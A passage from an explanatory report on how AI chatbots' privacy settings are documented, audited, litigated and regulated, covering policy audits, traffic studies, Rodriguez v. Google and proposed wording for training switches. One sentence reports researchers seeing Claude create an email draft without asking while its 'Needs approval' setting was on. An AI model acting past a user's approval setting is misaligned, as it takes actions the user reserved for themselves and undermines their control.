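Kochar and colleagues say they want data minimization to be "a legally enforceable default". Under their scheme, a product would collect only what the user's task requires, and a company that wanted more would need proof that the user understood and agreed. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, advises readers to treat the scheme as a proposal, not a description of current law.

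This premise affects the verdicts more than the counts, which it barely changes because a help page either describes an opt-out or doesn't. The researchers think Claude Code's auto mode falls short because a classifier approves actions that the user should decide on. Someone who believes that tired users approve too much could accept the same facts and prefer the classifier.

Of the 788 controls, 567 (72%) fitted the researchers' categories. The researchers take this as a sign that the categories cover existing products well, but they had revised the categories after seeing the controls, adding one for human review, so some of the fit resulted from that revision. Most of the other controls were of kinds the categories were not meant to cover. The 73 deletion controls, for instance, act on data a company already has, while the categories cover future processing.

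### Six developers' policies, read by hand

King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied fewer companies in more depth: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. Then they opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked from the sign-up pages, the chat window and the settings.

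This gave them 28 documents. They sorted the contents by hand into categories based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. They avoided language models because they worried about invented or inaccurate results.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to include minors' chats in training. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training on them.

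The information was also scattered, and the team needed six documents for OpenAI alone. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents, so a user who reads every email could still miss a change.

Some of these findings depend on how the researchers read vague language. Where a company wrote that it "may" train on chats, they assumed that it did unless it said otherwise. A policy that permits training doesn't prove that any took place, though the assumption is sensible for a cautious user. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* drops the researchers' word "appear" and says that all six companies feed users' chats back into their models.

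Reading by hand avoids a model's mistakes but not human error, and the paper contradicts itself in places. According to the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but a table lists one. According to the text, Amazon allows accounts from the age of 13, but according to the same table, it doesn't allow them for ages 13 to 18. If the table is right about Amazon, the finding about minors may apply to three companies instead of four.

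### Terms that have changed since

A document audit goes out of date quickly. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 past versions of AI companies' privacy policies and found 3,463 sentence-level changes. OpenAI had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months.

Some changes are easy to overlook, such as when Mistral, a French AI company, replaced "best practices" with "good practices" in describing how it filtered out personal data. Tao and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the sentences in 2025 policies contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", which leaves auditors a lot to interpret.

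King and colleagues updated their paper for Anthropic's move to training by default in September 2025. Other terms have changed since their review:

- Amazon's privacy notice now mentions developing generative AI models, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks policy changes.
- Anthropic did not require age checks in 2025. Since July 2026, its policy has said that it may ask users to confirm their age or identity. In Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company also says it filters or obscures sensitive data.
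- Meta had no clear training opt-out. In May 2026 it announced an incognito mode for conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp, as Chan (2026), in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, reported. A private mode is still different from an opt-out that covers ordinary chats.
- OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* notes that the new policy doesn't specify which kinds of purchase data advertisers send. OpenAI also says it shares "a bit of information with select partners" to advertise its own products on other sites.

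The paper is still a useful record of what the companies said in 2025, but a user who wants to change a setting should check the current page.

### What companies write and what products do

The main limit of both audits is that they record what companies say, so even an accurate count from current pages can include controls that don't work. Kochar and colleagues found 55 controls that require approval for agent actions. A setting like Claude's "Needs approval" would count as one of them, although Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking while that setting was on.

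*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with the traffic each produced when given the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see and do on a web page. All three policies named some outside companies but left out Clarity, so an auditor relying on the policies alone would have missed it.

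Documents can also understate what a setting does. Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, and in those sessions the researchers saw no outside company receive the conversation or the user's identity. The notices shown when a private chat opens are mostly about retention, training and personalization, so a user who wanted less tracking would have had little reason to choose the mode.

Traffic studies don't always test settings. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that nine of 42 chatbot platforms sent users' exact prompts to outside trackers, but it did not study whether the platforms honored users' consent choices. Testing that would require repeating the session with each choice and comparing the traffic.

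Opening a product can reveal problems that reading the policy on the company's website would not. *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (Bashir, 2025) examined 12 health chatbot apps by going through sign-up, looking at the controls inside and then reading the policies. Half of the apps showed no privacy policy during sign-up, and only two let people turn off data sharing then.

Software can also do some of the comparing. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that checks how an agent handles data against its privacy policy while the agent runs. The paper reports that many policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as Social Security numbers. An agent could therefore follow its policy and still pass such a number to an outside tool.

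### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table compares documents with six other ways to learn what a product does.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What a company promises or reserves the right to do | The product may behave differently |
| Traffic capture | What left the user's device and where it went first | Shows nothing after the data arrives |
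| Client code | What the installed program can do and which settings it checks | The company's servers run other code |
| Outside questioning | That a product can still use a particular fact | No answer doesn't prove that the fact is gone |
| Personal data request | What a company says it holds about one person | The company prepares the answer |
| Court discovery | Internal records, logs and sworn statements | Covers matters relevant to the case, often confidentially |
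| Regulator's inspection | Internal records and systems, compared with legal duties | Depends on the regulator's powers, staff and priorities |

Auditors cannot directly observe storage on the company's servers, human review, training, or deletion from those servers through documents, traffic captures, client code or outside questioning. Documents describe these stages but don't show what actually happens. Questioning comes closest, because a deleted fact that reappears in an answer, as in the FORGETMENOT tests, suggests that some copy survived.

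At the sharing stage, a capture shows data going from a user's browser to an outside company, but not data that the provider later sends from its own servers. Jazlan and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent information with fields related to two analytics services, Datadog and Statsig, to an address at chatgpt.com. The capture could not show whether OpenAI then sent any of it elsewhere.

A personal data request can reveal information about some of the hidden stages. Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask a company why it processes her data, who receives it and how long it expects to keep it. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains that the company must answer within a month. Under the paper's narrow reading, the right excludes data that a company derives from what people enter. In practice, people can still get some derived data, since ChatGPT exports include memory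 entries that the product wrote.

*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process for requesting personal data satisfactory at nearly all the major online services studied, but the amount of data they returned varied greatly. A person who receives a short file can't tell whether the company holds little data about her or searched for it badly.

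Settings that control training are even harder to audit. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), it is almost impossible to look up one person's data inside a trained model. A company could prompt the model for the data, but would have to warn that the results were incomplete and possibly invented.

A tenant who opted out of training before pasting her landlord's letter into ChatGPT may want to know whether OpenAI respected her choice. The help page describes only what should happen. A traffic capture would show the letter leaving her phone whether or not the opt-out worked, and the app's code might show that the switch sends her choice to the server. Asking ChatGPT about her landlord would test its memory feature, not whether the letter was used for training. A data request might confirm that OpenAI recorded her opt-out,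 but not that it kept the letter out of training.

She still couldn't tell from any of this whether OpenAI had selected the letter to train a particular model. If a later model repeated an unusual sentence from the letter, that would be evidence of training, but a model that never did so could still have trained on it. The best evidence would be OpenAI's selection records, which she can't inspect but a court or regulator might be able to demand.

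## Lawsuits and regulators

Someone has to bring a case or open an investigation before they can get a company's internal records. It isn't illegal in itself for a setting to do less than users expect, so most cases depend on what the company told people about the setting.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company offers a switch labeled "Don't save my recordings". When a user turns it on, the company deletes the audio but keeps written transcripts. The company could face four kinds of legal claim.

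| Claim | Who can bring it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deception under US consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state; consumers under some state laws | The company's words or omissions would probably mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to them |
| Invasion of privacy | Users | They reasonably expected privacy, and the intrusion was highly offensive |
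| Breach of contract | Users | The promise was part of the agreement, and the company broke it |
| Lack of transparency under the GDPR | European regulators, or the people affected | The company did not clearly explain what it does with personal data |

Deception fits this example best because the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The privacy claim is harder because the company would argue that keeping transcripts is routine, and courts don't usually treat routine commercial behavior as highly offensive. A contract claim could fail if the label on the switch was not part of the agreement.

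Companies often get wiretapping claims dismissed early by disputing a technical element, such as whether they intercepted a message in transit. Claims of unfair practices and invasion of privacy can be harder to dismiss because they depend on what a reasonable person would expect, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026).

European regulators can fine a company for spreading accurate information across too many pages, without having to find a user who was misled or harmed. In January 2019, France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million, partly because people had to go through several documents, sometimes in five or six steps, to learn how Google used their data for personalized ads.

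### Everalbum and Alexa

The FTC brought two cases about settings before chatbots were widely used. Both ended in settlements, so the details below are the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that could group pictures by the faces in them. In a 2018 help article, the company said it would not use face recognition unless the user turned it on. According to the FTC, only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU had that choice. For everyone else the feature was on by default, and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC said it had kept them all until at least October 2019.

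If the allegations are right, both were malfunctions. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep the benefit of using them. Everalbum paid no fine because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deception.

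Amazon told Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon had kept written transcripts of some recordings that users, including parents, had asked it to delete. A user checking the list of recordings could not have seen any such transcripts.

Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The FTC could seek a penalty this time because the case also involved a children's privacy law. The settlement barred Amazon from creating or improving its data products with voice data that people had asked it to delete. That is milder than Everalbum's remedy, which required deleting existing models.

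### Rodriguez v. Google: the switch

The best-documented case about a misleading setting, *Rodriguez v. Google*, concerned Google account settings rather than a chatbot. Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued in 2020 over the "Web & App Activity" setting and an option under it that covered "activity from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". Turning off the main setting also turned off the option.

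Many phone apps contain Firebase, a Google toolkit for developers. Its analytics tool was in 60% of the top apps, according to the plaintiffs' technical expert. It automatically sent Google information about how people interacted with ads, along with identifiers for their devices, whether or not they had turned the setting off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what Google said happened next:

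1. Google checked the user's settings.
2. If the user had turned the setting off, Google stored the data under a randomly generated identifier, separately from data linked to named accounts.
3. Internal rules prohibited employees from joining the two sets of data.

The setting controlled whether Google linked the activity to a person's account, but the plaintiffs thought it controlled whether Google collected the activity at all. The case shows that a company can be liable even if a switch works as its engineers intended.

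The settings page said users could choose what to save "in your Google Account". Google argued that people should have understood from this wording that it could still save data elsewhere. It also pointed to its privacy policy, which distinguished personal information from information that no longer identifies anyone.

Judge Richard Seeborg didn't accept that these texts settled the matter, because the descriptions of the setting made no such distinction and the definitions in the privacy policy didn't mention the setting. He also questioned Google's claim that users had consented. If the switch had no effect on this collection, it was unclear how anyone could have withdrawn consent, or avoided giving it except by not opening an account.

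### What the internal documents showed

The plaintiffs obtained Google employees' messages through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. Capturing network traffic could not have revealed these messages. In 2019 a Gmail employee wrote that Google would need to change its description to make clear that it still logged the data but did not link it to the account. Another thought Google's teams should not use the data at all when the setting was off, because that was what "most users expect".

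Other evidence was more damaging to Google. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026), Seeborg cites an email in which an employee called the wording "very deceptive" and said it gave people a "false sense of security". Google had also commissioned a survey in which participants expected the switch to stop the company from saving their activity.

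Google replied that the employees were suggesting improvements, as people at large technology companies often do, and that several of them didn't know the setting well. This is a reasonable objection to any single message, but a weaker answer to the survey, which measured what people outside Google expected.

The privacy claims probably survived because of the documents. In January 2025, Seeborg doubted that the data was sensitive enough to make collecting it highly offensive. He found no evidence that Google had used it to build detailed marketing profiles of people who had turned the setting off. But he thought a jury could find the conduct offensive because Google had continued despite its employees' concerns and knew that its wording was unclear.

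Some material from discovery stays secret. Seeborg let Google withhold six exhibits and parts of 16 others from the public to protect details of its internal systems and research.

Regulators can get similar evidence even if no user sues. The FTC can demand documents during an investigation, and European data protection authorities can inspect a company's premises and equipment. An inspector could in principle look for the tenant's letter in OpenAI's selection records.

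### The verdict and the rulings that followed

In September 2025, after three weeks of evidence, the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and the closely related claim of intrusion upon seclusion. It rejected a third claim under a California computer-access law. Judge Seeborg had dismissed the breach-of-contract claim long before trial.

The jury awarded $425,651,947, or about $4 for each of the 98 million people in the class. The plaintiffs had asked for $31.15 billion, or about $318 each. The jury's foreperson told the lawyers afterwards that Google's consent language "should be a little more obvious", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*.

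The plaintiffs then asked Seeborg to stop Google from collecting the data, order it to delete what it already had, and make it destroy any models or services it had built or changed with the data. They also asked for $2.36 billion of Google's profits. Google asked him to break up the class, which would have canceled the verdict.

Seeborg refused all of this on January 30, 2026. He let the collection continue because it was not illegal in itself. The violation came from what Google had told users, which Google had since changed. Google now says at the top of the settings page that "regardless of these settings" it can collect and use data not associated with a person's account.

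The change makes the page more accurate but leaves the data flow as it was. Google still records the app use of a person who turned the setting off in 2020 to prevent that. She can now learn this from the page, though the jury foreperson doubted that the average user reads much.

Seeborg rejected the demand that Google delete the data and destroy models because the plaintiffs had not shown how Google keeping the data would cause them irreparable harm. The jury had already compensated them for the value of the data, including what Google might earn from it later. Everalbum had agreed in a settlement to delete its models, so the FTC didn't have to prove this kind of harm to a judge.

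The claim for profits failed partly because of how the plaintiffs' expert had calculated them. He used the share of advertising revenue that Google "attributes" to measuring whether ads work. If an advertiser spent $100 and $55 of it led to downloads of its app, Google would attribute 55% of the revenue to measurement, but the advertiser had spent that $55 before Google measured anything. Comparing what advertisers spent with what they would have spent without the data would give a better estimate. Google's expert testified that about 80% of advertisers also used other companies' tools to check their ads, so the difference might be small.

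Google tried again to overturn the verdict, arguing that collecting data under a random identifier could not be highly offensive, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). Seeborg denied the request in late August 2026. "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost," he wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). He also denied the plaintiffs a new trial on the computer-access claim, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026).

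He also awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. If the award comes out of the verdict, a little under $3 per person will remain, before interest and other costs.

Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, 2026, so the verdict may not be final. The company had not yet made its arguments to the appeals court when MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) appeared two days later.

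### Lawsuits over AI products

None of the recent AI lawsuits in the table has produced a finding that a setting misled users. The second column gives the plaintiffs' allegations.

| Product | What the plaintiffs allege | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Google turned it on by default and tracked private messages | Judge dismissed the case on July 7, 2026, but allowed an amended complaint |
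| Otter.ai, a meeting recorder | It records people without everyone's consent and trains AI on the recordings | Main privacy claims went forward in August 2026 |
| Granola, a meeting recorder | It captures calls without telling all participants and trains on them by default | Users sued in July 2026 |
| Perplexity | It sent chats to Meta and Google, even in Incognito mode | Case ended on May 6, 2026, without a trial |
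| ChatGPT | Tracking code on the website sent users' questions to Meta and Google | OpenAI asked for dismissal in July 2026 |
| Grok chatbot | xAI shared conversations with third parties | A user sued on May 14, 2026 |

The Gemini case, *Thele v. Google*, concerned the default state of a setting called "Smart features". Thomas Thele said he had neither turned it on nor received notice of the change. The National Law Review noted that his complaint listed kinds of sensitive information Gemini could have found but did not identify particular messages.

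Judge Noel Wise held that this was not enough, because the plaintiffs had shown only what Gemini could do with their data, not what it had done. She added that they could avoid any future risk by turning the feature off. Vivian Wen, whose law firm often defends technology companies, expects the reasoning to matter in other AI privacy cases.

Wise's requirement is understandable, since a court shouldn't award damages for something that may never have happened. But it is difficult for users to meet, because Google knows which messages Gemini processed and a user would normally learn this through discovery. A case that fails at the start may never reach discovery.

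The people suing Otter had an easier time because they could point to recordings and transcripts of their own conversations. Otter argued that it only provides a service to the meeting's host. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee found it plausible that Otter was an outside eavesdropper, because the plaintiffs alleged that it had kept and used conversations for its own purposes, including training (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so she did not decide whether Otter had done any of this. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026).

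Meeting recorders capture everyone on a call, but the host controls the settings. Chatbots mostly don't have this problem. In its privacy policy, Otter left it to customers to get consent from their coworkers and friends. Other people on the call may not have an Otter account, and therefore may have no setting to turn off.

Granola may be harder to notice, because it records audio directly from a user's computer, without a bot in the meeting. The company acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract data from a model after training, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*. A participant who finds out later and objects can't undo the training, which is one reason plaintiffs and regulators ask for the deletion of whole models.

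The Perplexity case came closest to addressing what a private mode does. The plaintiff alleged that trackers sent conversations to Meta and Google even when people used Incognito. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* reports that he sued on March 31, 2026, and dropped the case five weeks later. The blogger behind Pixel Envy could not tell why, and rightly pointed out that dropping a case doesn't show that its claims were unfounded.

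The ChatGPT and Grok lawsuits are about data sharing in general, not a setting that failed. Amargo Couture sued OpenAI on May 13 over tracking code on the ChatGPT website, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Austin Skaggs makes a similar complaint about the Grok chatbot, but his case does not concern the code that Grok Build uploaded.

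### Could Grok Build users sue?

No one seems to have sued over the Grok Build uploads. A developer who did could probably meet Wise's requirement more easily than Thele did, by using a traffic capture or the program's logs as evidence of her own uploads. She might also cite the cost of replacing exposed passwords and access keys, a step Axios noted might be necessary.

She would have a harder time arguing that the switch misled her, because Google had described its setting in terms of what it would save, while the name of xAI's switch refers only to improving the model. Her stronger argument would be that xAI should have told her about the upload before it began. xAI would presumably point to its terms and privacy policy.

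### Regulators and chatbots

Regulators examining chatbots have focused mostly on training data, children and general transparency. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million after finding that its privacy policy was inadequate and that it had not identified a legal basis for using people's data. Canada's privacy commissioner has concluded an investigation into OpenAI's training on personal information, but according to Pixel Envy, the investigation does not seem to have covered sharing data for targeted ads.

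These cases affect what companies may collect and what they must explain. But a regulator could find a chatbot's privacy policy inadequate without testing whether its delete button works. The FTC's complaints against Everalbum and Amazon are still better models for a case about a setting, because the FTC compared a specific promise with what the company did afterwards.

### Why few cases reach a judgment

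Many companies' terms contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. These clauses usually also stop users from suing as a group. Few people would go through arbitration alone over $4, and the results are often confidential.

Arbitration doesn't always favor the company. Mealey's *Judge Permits 'Mass Opt-Out' From Eavesdropping Class Action Against Google* (2025) reports that nearly 70,000 Google Assistant users asked to leave a class action to arbitrate instead. Google objected, but the judge allowed it. A company often has to pay fees for each arbitration, so thousands of small claims at once can be expensive.

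Without arbitration, users still have to persuade a judge that they belong in one class. Rodriguez succeeded because everyone had turned off the same setting and Google had described it to them all in the same way. Google argued that the harm depended on which apps each person used, since data from a sleep apnea app is more private than data from a shopping app. Seeborg answered that the plaintiffs mainly objected to the misleading description, which was the same for all of them. In separate litigation over data collection in Chrome, users failed to get a class certified and are pursuing individual claims, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*.

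Courts also disagree about what counts as harm or eavesdropping. One judge let a claim proceed against Invoca, which analyzes business phone calls. The judge considered it important whether a vendor could use a conversation for its own purposes, and the plaintiffs alleged that Invoca did. In January 2026, another judge dismissed a federal wiretapping claim against the phone platform RingCentral and a dental company that used it. Holland & Knight (2026) describes both rulings. The choice of state or federal law can therefore decide whether a case goes forward.

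Broad privacy policies give companies another defense. OpenAI argues that Couture consented to any sharing when she accepted its privacy policy and typed her questions, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (2026). That argument worked in *Hammerling v. Google*, where an appeals court held in 2024 that users could not expect privacy in app activity that Google's policy expressly said it tracked.

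The same court was less receptive later that year in *Calhoun v. Google*, because Google had made a more specific promise about Chrome. Users said they believed Chrome would not send Google their personal information unless they synced the browser with their accounts. The court held that consent depended on whether a reasonable user reading all of Google's statements would think she was agreeing to the data collection. A specific promise beside a switch can therefore outweigh a general warning in a long policy. Couture's case doesn't seem to involve such a promise, which may help OpenAI.

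Plaintiffs can also use a company's own policy against it. In the Otter case, they say a person had to combine two passages to learn how long Otter kept conversations. In one, Otter said it kept data as long as its purposes required, and in the other it listed training AI as a purpose. They argue that because training has no obvious end, Otter could keep the recordings indefinitely.

Cases that survive these obstacles often settle. Google agreed to pay $62 million over claims that it had stored people's locations after they turned off the Location History setting. The money goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers and outside organizations, and users get nothing. A divided appeals court approved this in August 2026 because paying everyone in the class would be "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*. The settlement spared both sides the risk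 of a trial, but no jury decided whether Google had misled people about the setting.

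## What a setting should disclose

In the *Rodriguez* case, Google reworded its settings page, which let users find out about the data flow but didn't change it. Other companies could also close many gaps by rewording the text around a switch, but some gaps would remain until the company changed the product.

### Seven rules for the text around a switch

The rules in the table draw on proposals by Christakis and by Kwesi and colleagues, and on existing law.

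| Rule | Gap it addresses | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Name the data stage | Wrong-stage gap | "Improve the model" in Grok Build governed only training |
| Separate sending, storage and training | Wrong-stage gap, or one switch with two effects | Gemini's "Keep Activity" controls both history and training |
| Show the default | Users don't know whether they need to act | Companies document the default for only 40% of settings and actions |
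| State exceptions beside the switch | Exception | Anthropic may train safety models on flagged chats |
| Warn before an override | Override | A thumbs up in ChatGPT releases the whole conversation |
| State whether the choice covers past data | Choice that applies only to future data | ChatGPT's opt-out covers new conversations |
| Announce changes | A habit that stops working | Deleting a Claude chat no longer deletes related memories |

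For a delete button, the company should also name any saved memories or files that would remain, and offer to delete them.

A clearer label cannot fix a setting that malfunctions, such as a switch that turns itself back on. It only makes it easier to see that the setting does not work as described, which can help a regulator.

The text also has to be where people look. Apple's switch for "Improve Siri & Dictation" is in the device's privacy settings, under analytics, rather than in the assistant's main menu. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) gives this as an example of placement that may not match what users expect.

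### Christakis's ten recommendations

Christakis would start by giving chat history, storage periods and training separate settings. A Gemini user could then keep her chat history while turning training off, and a Claude user could allow training without agreeing to five years of storage.

He would also split "improvement" into separate categories for training, for analytics and debugging, and for safety. It isn't clear whether users could refuse the safety uses or would only see them listed. A related recommendation is that companies not describe ordinary operations, such as server monitoring, as improvement. A rating should not cancel an opt-out, or should do so only after a warning that the user can't miss.

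Two recommendations concern human review. The first is that every chatbot carry a standard notice that people may read some chats, including how long those chats are kept. Google already comes close, because it tells Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The second is that, where feasible, companies also tell users when their chats have been sent to a reviewer, or keep a log that users can check, so that users can find out whether review happened.

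Christakis also wants companies to explain which outside firms and internal teams can read the text of a chat, and which receive only redacted or derived data. A chatbot would show a notice when it passes data to another service, such as a map or email program, and users could turn the sharing off without losing the main functions.

Companies that train on chats would have to publish what they do to stop models from repeating those chats, and how much risk remains. Lawyers, doctors, journalists and others with sensitive work could choose a mode with no training and with storage limits that outsiders can verify.

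He asks companies to work out the legal and privacy questions about advertising before they launch it, especially in Europe. OpenAI's test in the United States began with personalized ads switched on, which could draw on past chats and memories. The later audit by Kochar and colleagues found a documented opt-out from ad personalization in 10 of the 23 products to which the question applied.

The most ambitious recommendation is a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, starting with health. Chats in this mode would not be used for advertising, or for training except in narrow safety cases. Staff would not read random samples of them, and the company would record any access. Users could keep a health profile listing their medications and allergies, which the chatbot would use only in this mode.

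A temporary chat doesn't offer what Sealed Mode would, because staff may still have access and the user has to explain her condition again next time. Sealed Mode would therefore require new engineering and new rules for employees. A company that only renamed its temporary chats "Sealed Mode" would badly mislead people.

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis connects this to the "AI privilege" that Altman called for, arguing that a company can't credibly ask courts to stay out of sensitive chats while freely reusing them itself. In June 2026, he published a second part of the study, with nineteen recommendations about courts and governments.

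### "Improve the model", rewritten

The full name of ChatGPT's switch is "Improve the model for everyone". In the version Christakis quotes, the text beneath it does mention training, and adds that this "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues call the appeal guilt-shaming, because refusing sounds selfish. That seems a little harsh, since training on chats may well improve the product, but the text gives only a reason to agree.

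Under the seven rules, the setting could look like this:

> **Let OpenAI train its models on my chats**
>
> Allowed (the default) / Not allowed
>
> These are the models everyone uses. If you choose "Not allowed", OpenAI won't train on chats you start from now on, but it may still train on older ones. If you rate an answer, OpenAI may train on that whole chat anyway. Whatever you choose, OpenAI receives and stores your chats, and staff may read some of them for safety, support or legal reasons. Voice and Codex have separate settings.

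The new name identifies the data stage and who does the training. The first sentence answers a question from the nine-control study, where one participant wondered whether the data trained only her own chatbot. "Allowed" and "Not allowed" are harder to misread than a colored switch.

A user who pressed thumbs up after opting out would see a second message: "If you send this rating, OpenAI may train on this whole chat." The send and cancel buttons would be the same size.

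Some details can go on a linked page. The exception for Daybreak, for example, affects only people in that program, and OpenAI could tell them when they join. Showing everyone the date the setting last changed would be more useful. The people who reported in September 2026 that their switch had come back on could then have checked whether it changed in May or that morning.

The rewritten text has about 70 words, compared with 21 under the existing name. Nobody has tested it on users, and they might find parts of it confusing.

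### What the law already requires

The GDPR, in force since 2018, requires companies to explain in clear and plain language how they use personal data. When they collect the data, they must also state what it is for and how long they will keep it, or how they will set that period.

If a company relies on consent, the user has to agree actively. A training switch that is on by default doesn't meet that standard, so the company needs another legal basis. It can claim a legitimate interest in training, which gives users a right to object. Christakis questions whether consent to Anthropic's training is specific enough when the same choice extends storage to five years.

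Good disclosure does not relieve a company of its other duties. Christakis cites a 2024 report by a European Data Protection Board task force on ChatGPT, which concluded that companies can't shift their responsibility for complying with the law to users. Google's warning about reviewers is helpful, but Google must still protect whatever people type after seeing it.

California's regulations are more detailed. The state's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), publishes the version that took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies when a business asks for consent or handles a request under the state's privacy law, such as a request to stop selling someone's data:

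- The more private choice can't take longer or be harder to make than the less private one. "Accept All" next to "More Information" fails this test, and so does a "yes" button that stands out more than "no".
- A switch marked only "on" or "off" is confusing unless the business adds words that explain it.
- A business can't make people accept an unrelated use of their data to get the service they came for. An app that finds cheap gas may need a driver's location, but it can't require her to let it sell that location too.
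- Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does silence.
- Businesses have to test that their methods work.

A design that breaks these rules may be a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs people's choices, whether or not the business intended it to. Agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations* lists another change from January 2026, which requires businesses to confirm a person's opt-out from the sale or sharing of their data. A similar confirmation for training opt-outs would give users a record of their choice.

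These sections of the regulations don't mention AI training. They would govern a training switch only if the business needed consent to train, and whether it does depends partly on what a reasonable user expects. CPPA gives the example of a cloud storage company that uses customers' data to develop an unrelated face-recognition service. The weak link between the two services counts against using the data without consent. A chatbot company could argue that training on chats is much more closely related to its service. A user who typed in a medical history to get advice might disagree, and the regulations don't settle the point.

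Clear and prominent disclosure also affects what users can reasonably expect, so a company has a stronger argument that it doesn't need consent if it explains training beside the chat box than if it explains it on a help page. A business that wants to use data for a new, incompatible purpose has to give a new notice, which is similar to the rule about announcing changes.

State legislatures also introduced around 100 bills specifically about chatbots this year, and 16 became law, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published on a Virginia legislative website. Some of these laws may not have taken effect yet. The state laws that Kwesi and colleagues describe deal with suicide prevention, AI in mental-health treatment and notices to users of emotionally responsive chatbots. None of them, as described, governs the wording of a training or deletion setting.

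### Whether people take notices in

A notice can meet every legal requirement and still have no effect on the person who sees it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 participants discussed policy issues with a chatbot. In one group, which first saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, 97.8% remembered the label afterwards. In another group, which saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, 79.1% remembered the disclosure. The disclosure also made the chatbot less persuasive.

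These rates are high, but participants saw the notice just before the chat and were asked about it at the end of the study. In the control group, which saw no AI label, 29.5% reported seeing one. The recall figures therefore probably include some guesses, and a survey that only asks people whether they have seen a privacy notice could be misleading.

The experiment did not concern privacy, but two other studies tested privacy notices in a chatbot. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, computer science students used a simulated ChatGPT with and without a panel that appeared when they tried to send a message. The panel highlighted sensitive details and offered to remove them, replace them with false ones, or make them more general. It also pointed students to two of ChatGPT's own privacy controls. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating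 User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) concludes that such a panel could help people learn about privacy gradually as they chat.

A panel like this reaches people at the right time, which a help page rarely does. But computer science students may understand it better than most users, and people may soon click through a warning that interrupts message after message, as developers do with permission prompts. Neither study shows how many people would choose a different setting because of a notice.

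In the nine-control study, the training opt-out itself seems to have alerted some participants to training, and a more explicit label would alert more people. That is a reason to use one, but it also gives companies a commercial reason to prefer vaguer wording such as "improve". Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting the opposite risk, that people who feel in control may disclose more.

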